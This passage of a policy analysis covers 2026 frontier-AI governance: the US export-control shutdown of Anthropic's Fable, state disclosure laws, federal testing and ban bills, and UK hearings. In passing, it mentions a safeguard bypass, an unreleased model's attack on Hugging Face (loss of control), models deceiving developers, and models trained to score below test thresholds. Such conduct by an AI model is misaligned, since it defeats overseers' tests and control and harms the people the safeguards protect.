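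Most outside specialists who spoke publicly agreed with Anthropic about the bypass. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. More than 100 security experts signed an open letter making a similar case. They could judge only the evidence they had seen, and if officials had stronger evidence, they have not shown it. The government had good reason to care whether Fable's safeguards worked, because Anthropic itself had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. But the published evidence suggests that the safeguards worked well enough and that the order was an overreaction.

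Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", and that CAISI was responsible for assessing models, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A published assessment would help reconcile these accounts, but CAISI was under instructions not to publish any.

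### Private terms, and the next company

Lutnick lifted the controls on the condition that Anthropic look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or if "circumstances change", according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to help with the tests, and computing power.

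These terms don't fit easily into the usual categories of rules. Anthropic agreed to them, but the government can punish a breach by taking the company's best products off the market. They bind only Anthropic, and any other company would have to guess whether the same terms would apply to it.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Officials cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners. The White House called participation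 voluntary.

Kessler was more candid about why a company might volunteer. When Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked him how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A request from an agency with such tools works much like a licensing requirement, whatever the order's wording. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours technological growth, agree on this. The latter's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

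### A framework that the public cannot read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August. It then told a handful of technology firms at a meeting that it would not publish the framework but planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The decision not to publish added to industry worries that firms outside the meeting might not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results of a review or even confirm that one took place. OpenAI did disclose that it had submitted its Astra model, and Altman called the process "productive".

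The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September. These revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

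The administration has been more open about its other arrangement with developers, the September accord. On 3 December it announced that the signatories would hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which export-control law lets the department use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The department has often sent them to chip makers about customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the Anthropic letter unprecedented in its breadth, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

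The department's legal case needs several steps, and most of them are open to challenge.

1. The model must be something the law controls. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence that applies to users from certain countries, among them China and Russia, and it did not mention cybersecurity, as Gizmodo notes. It also cited a statute on emerging technologies essential to national security, which is the better fit.
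2. Access must count as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.
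3. If access alone is not an export, the answers might be. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that an answer containing the information needed to build a cyberweapon could itself be controlled technology. That might justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which takes the argument back to the disputed facts.

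In response to the second objection, the department could argue that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers to enough questions. Anthropic itself has complained of this. This argument has some merit, but the rules exempt the finished form of ordinary software even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

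In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein still considers the legal basis plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock seems closer to right about foreign users inside the United States, where the department's authority depends on access being a "release". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which makes a ruling on these questions less likely.

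### What a drug maker or reactor operator could have demanded

The FDA and the NRC can also stop a dangerous activity quickly. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend its approval at once, as the secretary did with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. The NRC can issue an order to a reactor operator that takes effect immediately. In both cases the company can then demand a hearing.

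| | Drug maker | Reactor operator | Anthropic in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping | Listed in a statute | Set out in published rules and the plant's licence | No published criteria for AI models |
| Reasons | Written notice of the grounds | The order must state the violation or hazard | A letter without details of the threat |
| Hearing | Before withdrawal, or promptly after an emergency suspension | On request, after the event if the order is urgent | None; private talks |
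| Courts | Can review the decision | Can review the decision | Congress exempted export controls from most ordinary review |
| Others in the same position | Same statute | Same rules | No similar order |

Companies subject to export controls can still argue in court that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. But they cannot bring the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence, which would have been Anthropic's most natural complaint.

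The critics worry about unequal treatment as much as the lack of a hearing. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's denial that the two disputes were connected. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use secret approvals to favour a company in which his family had invested, or to give one political party's committee early access to a model before an election. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect either under the present system.

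### Speed and secrecy

The best argument for what the government did is that it was fast. Anyone who learns of a serious bypass can use it within hours, while a formal procedure may take years. In October 2020 the FDA proposed to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a trial found no benefit. The maker demanded a hearing, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In that time, a frontier model would have been replaced several times. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos, and it wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models.

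The government can act quickly and still hold a hearing, however. Under their emergency powers, the FDA and NRC can act first and allow a hearing afterwards. A hearing within a week of 12 June would have caused no delay, and both sides would have had to produce their evidence while the model was still switched off.

Publishing a cyber test would show attackers what officials fear most, and developers might train their models to score below the threshold. These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but not the rules of procedure. The NRC withholds details of the attacks that plants must withstand, yet anyone can read how it grants or suspends a licence.

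Defenders can also say that Trump was elected and Anthropic's executives were not. This gives the system a democratic element that company commitments lack. But voters cannot easily judge a president on rules they are not allowed to read. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order was designed to bypass both ordinary rulemaking and the courts.

The five questions show how much this system leaves to a few officials. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, and the White House and Commerce Department judge the remaining risk without stating how much is acceptable. Developers hold most of the evidence and show some of it to the government. The order puts no burden of proof on them, but Anthropic had to satisfy officials before Fable could return. Export controls can stop a release, and for two weeks they kept Anthropic's foreign staff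 from using the new models. They do not stop American staff from training or testing a model, so they would have been little use against the attack on Hugging Face a month later. The president can overrule all these officials, but Congress can do so only by passing a law. Members of both parties used Kessler's hearing mainly to complain. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies.

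### Proposals for a lawful emergency power

The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, published an analysis after Fable's return that proposes three reforms.

1. The Commerce Department should publish its criteria for restricting a model, and Congress should then put them into statute. They would cover the capabilities that trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Some technical details could stay classified.
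2. Congress should divide the work by statute. CAISI would assess models, the export-control bureau could restrict one only on CAISI's written finding, and the government's cyber-defence agency would supply information about threats.
3. Before an emergency shutdown, the government should make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal.

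The second reform addresses the oddest feature of the Fable case, which is that the government's own model testers, at CAISI, had no formal part in the decision. The reform would need money because CAISI is small, and political protection because the White House removed CAISI's new head in April after a few days in the job.

The third is too strict in requiring a finding of ongoing harm, which would prevent the government from acting until somebody had been hurt. Drug and nuclear regulators can act on a serious danger. The time limit would not have helped Anthropic, since the controls lasted only 18 days. The report to Congress would have mattered more, because legislators would have had the government's evidence in June instead of a month later at a budget hearing.

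None of the three reforms would clearly have covered GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited that release after a request from officials, so there was no order to justify, report or appeal against. A statute would also have to make officials disclose such requests, or officials could avoid the new procedure by making requests instead of issuing orders. The Center for American Progress wants court review and possibly a power for Congress to override restrictions, and bills already before Congress would replace parts of the current system. Because the Supreme Court struck down the kind of veto that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy once had, Congress could override a president's decision only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

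## American state laws and federal bills: disclosure, testing or prohibition

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, while Congress has passed none. The state laws mainly require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Some of the bills before Congress would add compulsory tests and let the government stop a model. One would ban a class of AI and imprison people who built it.

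### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The company must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

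SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks. They can report serious dangers to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. These protections may prove to be the law's most useful part, because staff often know about a problem long before outsiders do.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The final version takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators had already removed a section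 on whistleblowers, whom the state's general labour law partly protects.

Illinois followed in early 2026 with SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the other two as transparency legislation and writes that Anthropic helped pass all three.

An early dispute over SB 53 showed how hard it is to enforce a safety framework that a company writes for itself, because the company can cite loose wording in its defence. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

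SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts even without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could probably have argued that it had no duty to report the attack.

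### Testing, with a power to block

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws had been right while the risks were uncertain, but were no longer enough. He wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Anthropic (2026) published the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

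These companies would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the first three worse. At least one independent evaluator would then examine the models, read the company's unredacted reports, and publish a review that identified any disagreements with them. An agency could fine the company, bar it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. It could act if the company had skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

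Anthropic also lists several protections against political favouritism that legislators could combine. The agency would have to treat models of equal capability alike, and could not help or harm a developer for reasons unrelated to the four risks. It might have to ask a court for each penalty, with temporary orders for imminent dangers. Developers would get a fast appeal.

Another option would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so Amazon's report would not have been enough to shut down Fable. This protection goes too far, because if government testers found a danger that the evaluator had missed, they would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access before anyone could act on it. The framework also doesn't define "significant" numerically, so evaluators would largely decide how much risk the public must accept.

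Amodei's essay of November 2026 proposes stricter rules. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed private testers would run compulsory tests, and the law would require embedded evaluators. The government could also block the training or use of a model whose capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This power would cover unreleased models, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

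The most novel proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, which keeps a reaction from running away. Suppose that a developer needs 90 days to build a model with the help of its latest one, and so produces about four generations a year. The number of generations would become

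365 ÷ (90 + 60) ≈ 2.4 with a 60-day wait

365 ÷ (90 + 90) ≈ 2.0 with a 90-day wait

Anthropic's own 14-day wait would leave about 3.5. These figures exaggerate the effect, since older models would go on helping in the meantime.

Zvi Mowshowitz broadly supports the five principles but doubts they would have much effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), he points out that the leading laboratories already test their models and use outside testers. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. The fifth principle depends on solving this problem too, because someone has to decide whether safeguards have kept pace.

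### The bills before Congress

The most developed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It grew out of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

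The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts developers by their size over the previous three years. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, would publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it had followed it. A very large one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, would also need a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework itself was good enough.

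Unlike SB 53, the bill says what "good enough" means. The anticipated benefits of a model must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This sounds reasonable, but it could permit a great deal. Suppose that a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and that the worst accident would do $1 trillion of damage. Read literally, the test allows any probability p for which

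p × $1,000 billion < $50 billion

or anything below 5%. A reactor with a 5% chance of such an accident would never get a licence. The test also doesn't ask who receives the benefits, so convenience for a developer's customers could offset deaths among people who never used its model. Congress would do better to add an upper limit, as British nuclear regulators did.

The bill treats any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if it injures no one, so OpenAI would have had to report the July attack. But the under secretary who runs the scheme could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, although the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote.

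The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary. A company that defied the order would face fines of up to $10 million and possible criminal charges, according to PolicyRisk. For a company that only just qualifies as very large, $10 million is 0.2% of three years' revenue, so the criminal charges would be the main deterrent. Unlike the Atlantic Council's proposed emergency power, the bill would let the government act before anyone was hurt.

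Two other proposals would have the government do the testing. The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They would have to take part in the testing before releasing a model but would not have to pass, so the bill would mainly inform Congress. Within 360 days the department would recommend a permanent system of oversight. MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, notes approvingly in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the options even include nationalisation. In the House, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer wants compulsory government review and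 has said that private audits alone are not enough, according to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

### Prohibition

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

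The bill's sponsors define superintelligence slightly differently in two documents. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both documents also include any system capable of disempowering humanity. The summary's wording would be harder to apply, because a developer could hardly know whether a model that writes code better than most programmers but fails at simpler tasks "matches" a human.

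The bill's reach depends more on its "precursor" traits. It lists six that "could lead to" superintelligence and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release attributes both abilities to existing models. The article adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

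As the bill is written, this criticism is right. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker, and it would be hard to argue that this does not greatly accelerate the company's research. The sponsors could reply that they intend the ban to cover existing systems, and that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities before any system returned to use. But nobody knows how to remove a model's ability to do AI research while keeping its ability to write software. Unless Congress defined the prohibited trait more narrowly, the bill would probably ban most of the best coding models permanently.

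Several employees of AI companies still support the bill. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". If he is right about the range of outcomes, a broad ban may be justified even if it stops some useful systems. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would forbid only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might back it. That bill would need to define the term carefully, because the Sanders-Casar text uses it once without defining it.

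Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that a cabinet department deciding which AI systems may proceed would become political. The events of June 2026 make this a fair concern. The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will, and the secretary running the new department would have far more power over developers than Lutnick had over Anthropic.

| Measure | Models or developers covered | Who tests | What the government could stop |
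|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Over 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million revenue | The developer | Nothing directly; it can seek fines |
| Anthropic's June framework | Over 10^25, plus high AI revenue or spending | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Releases; in extreme cases, models in use |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26; strictest for very large developers | The developer, an auditor and a licensed verifier | Development or use, in an emergency |
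| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Over 10^26 | The Energy Department | Release by a developer that refuses the tests |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Pause above 10^25; ban based on capabilities | A new department | Development, possession, funding and use |

### Public agency or licensed private testers?

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers follow an idea called regulatory markets, which Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019, before Clark co-founded Anthropic. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show they would achieve it. Every company must hire one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checks their results and revokes the licences of those that fail. Amodei offers this as an alternative to testing by a public agency.

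Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue that testing methods change too quickly to be written into a statute. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving technical standards out of the law. Fathom, a group that campaigns for licensed verifiers, likes that it combines one public standard with competing ways to meet it. Private firms can also offer salaries closer to those at AI developers, which CAISI cannot.

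American aviation shows the risk of letting manufacturers approve their own designs. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. By late 2016 it had delegated nearly nine-tenths of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this, and the pilots' manual did not mention the software. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

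In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. But the FAA itself also failed. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime, and the agency still let it fly. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the employees who act for it, and made it an offence for their managers to interfere.

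Licensed verifiers would be outside companies, so a European scandal is a closer comparison than Boeing. TÜV Rheinland, a private German firm authorised to certify medical devices, repeatedly approved the quality controls of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. PIP was filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. It knew in advance when TÜV's inspectors were coming and hid the evidence before they arrived. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers like TÜV had no general duty to make surprise inspections.

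A tester's independence depends on who hires and pays it, as well as who owns it. Under the FRONTIER Act the developer hires its verifier, and a verifier that finds too many faults may lose the contract. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common fund pay them. Legislators should adopt both suggestions because they would remove much of the incentive to be lenient.

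A harder problem for the government is detecting when a private regulator has failed. Aviation regulators can calculate an accident rate from millions of flights a year. A verifier that approves unsafe frontier models could have a clean record for years, and the first clear evidence against it might be a catastrophe. The government would need its own testers, skilled enough to catch mistakes, to repeat some of the verifier's work. If it has to build that capacity anyway, it might as well run the most important tests itself and leave routine audits to private firms.

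### Whom would the rules favour?

When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has since made that accusation, arguing that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers let the incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complains that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI but none on controlling the officials who could switch it off. This second complaint is unfair to Anthropic's June framework, which has a section on controlling those officials.

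Anthropic's views have changed. In 2024 it asked California legislators to amend SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed, so that the state could not enforce it before any harm had occurred. Amodei now says he had mixed feelings about the bill because fixed requirements can consume most of a company's compliance effort while missing the main risks. His explanation is plausible because Anthropic found the same problem in its own policy. A critic could reply that Anthropic opposed firm rules when it was smaller and began to support them once it could afford to comply.

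It is more useful to ask what each rule would do. Some features would help large developers whatever their motives:

- a licensing system with so few verifiers that newcomers wait months for one
- a promise that a company which follows the rules cannot be sued
- federal displacement of stricter state laws
- standards copied from what the leading companies already do

Some proposals would bind the largest AI companies. Most start-ups would be exempt because they fall below the revenue and spending thresholds. A waiting period would hurt the leading company most, since rivals could catch up during it. Liability for harm would cost the largest companies most because they have the most users.

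Anthropic's proposals contain more of the second group than critics admit. Its framework rejects immunity for companies that comply and would let federal law override state law only narrowly. But the framework would also cost Anthropic less than it would cost rivals that do less testing today. Amodei has also asked for a block on shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. This would hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, though there are security reasons for it too.

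OpenAI has lobbied for parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to amuse, who thinks the bill's sponsors recognize the danger of a shortage of verifiers but haven't solved it. The bill would have Congress's auditors examine the market for verifiers every year. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology finds it revealing that OpenAI's own legislative proposal specifies how federal law would displace state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure risk.

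### Should federal law displace state law?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can use this power to set minimum standards that states may exceed, or to bar states from going further than federal law. In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without creating any federal rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

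Supporters of displacing state AI laws say that a company should not need to satisfy fifty legislatures to sell one product. They also object on democratic grounds that a Californian law can shape the models Texans use, even though Texans have no vote in California. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposed a compromise in October 2025. Frontier developers would disclose how they handle risk, and for three years states could not pass certain kinds of AI law. Courts could still award damages for harm.

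State laws on frontier safety differ little so far. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, copies much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The bill would leave states their laws on consumer protection and children but displace their rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of such rules, so the two states would probably lose the ability to strengthen them.

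In June Anthropic said that Congress should displace state law only if it passed rules at least as strong as the company's own proposals, and only on the subjects those rules covered. By November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed. A floor is the better choice for now, because if Congress passed a weak law as a ceiling, the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate would make that law very difficult to correct.

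### The polls and the November elections

Polls show strong support for binding rules, but the wording matters. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. The figure matches a spring 2025 survey in which Gallup asked people to choose between maintaining rules for "AI safety and data security", even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules. About one in ten chose speed. The question included data security, which is popular in its own right, and referred to maintaining rules when few existed for frontier models.

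In a survey for the Future of Life Institute later that year, 64% of respondents said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would require proof of safety first, as with new drugs, and people who want a permanent ban. The polls show that most Americans reject leaving safety to developers, but they don't show which of these bills Americans would choose.

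In November 2026 Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, by Wiblin's count. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue. Voters also passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, but Landes attributes those mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

The new majority still cannot pass a strong law alone. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need

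60 − 56 = 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster

67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators, and 290 − 250 = 40 Republicans in the House, to override a veto

Four is achievable, since Hawley and several other Republican senators already favour action, but eleven or forty would be much harder. Wiblin therefore expects more from measures that both parties like, such as whistleblower protections and compulsory incident reports to Congress, and from attaching rules to bills that must pass, such as the annual defence budget.

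All the current bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the agenda in both chambers and chair the committees that decide which bills get a hearing, but the president can still refuse to sign what they pass. When Amodei published his November proposals, Casar, a Democrat, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

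## The United Kingdom: a parliament pressing for a law

Britain has no statute on frontier AI either, although its government runs one of the world's best-known teams for testing it. In the autumn of 2026 two parliamentary committees asked for a law, and ministers would not promise one. The government controls most of the House of Commons timetable, so a bill that ministers oppose rarely gets far. But MPs don't need the government's support to question people, publish what they learn and make ministers explain themselves.

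### An institute that tests by consent

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the first AI Safety Summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year, several times what the American government spends on its testing centre. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. AISI tests frontier models, often before release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

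However, developers do not have to give AISI access to their models. Companies at the 2023 summit agreed to let governments test new models before release. But according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee found in 2024 that some developers had not given the institute access, and it asked the government to name any that had refused.

Access became a problem again in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only some American organisations could have it. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official explained that the developers were American companies and that the policy applied to every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The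 Trump administration dropped the request 17 days later, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work.

British ministers and MPs had no formal say in either decision. A British law requiring access might not have helped, because the companies could still have chosen to obey Washington, but it would at least have given them a legal reason to object.

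AISI also has no power to act on what it finds. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in October that it does not certify models and cannot block the release of one it considers dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for AISI, agreed that the whole system was voluntary for now, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

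### The hearing of 13 October

De Zoete and Little were answering the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat MPs chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne. In September the committee had invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to give evidence. Its announcement, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), said MPs might ask whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing.

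The committee heard four former employees of AI developers first, so that it could put their evidence to the companies. They described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons for staff to keep quiet, according to SCL, the British society for technology lawyers. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a former OpenAI researcher told MPs about an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5%. This second-hand remark is weak evidence of the true probability, but it suggests that people in the industry discuss estimates that their companies' safety frameworks leave out.

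The companies disagreed about legislation. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic, who also sits in the House of Lords, said rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some mandatory elements, beginning with incident reports. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said his company's priority was to work on standards, and Rob Sherman of Meta pointed out that Britain already had regulators for particular industries.

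Duff Gordon also said that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He and Booth-Smith said their companies would act if AISI or the intelligence agencies showed that a model was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* adds that the companies do not always control a model that another company hosts. This was perhaps the day's most useful admission for anyone drafting a law, because an order addressed only to the developer might not switch the model off.

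Byrne told Wired that he had wanted to expose the companies' differences and show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. He had evidently made up his mind before the hearing. But the developers gave their own answers, and two of the four had asked for binding rules.

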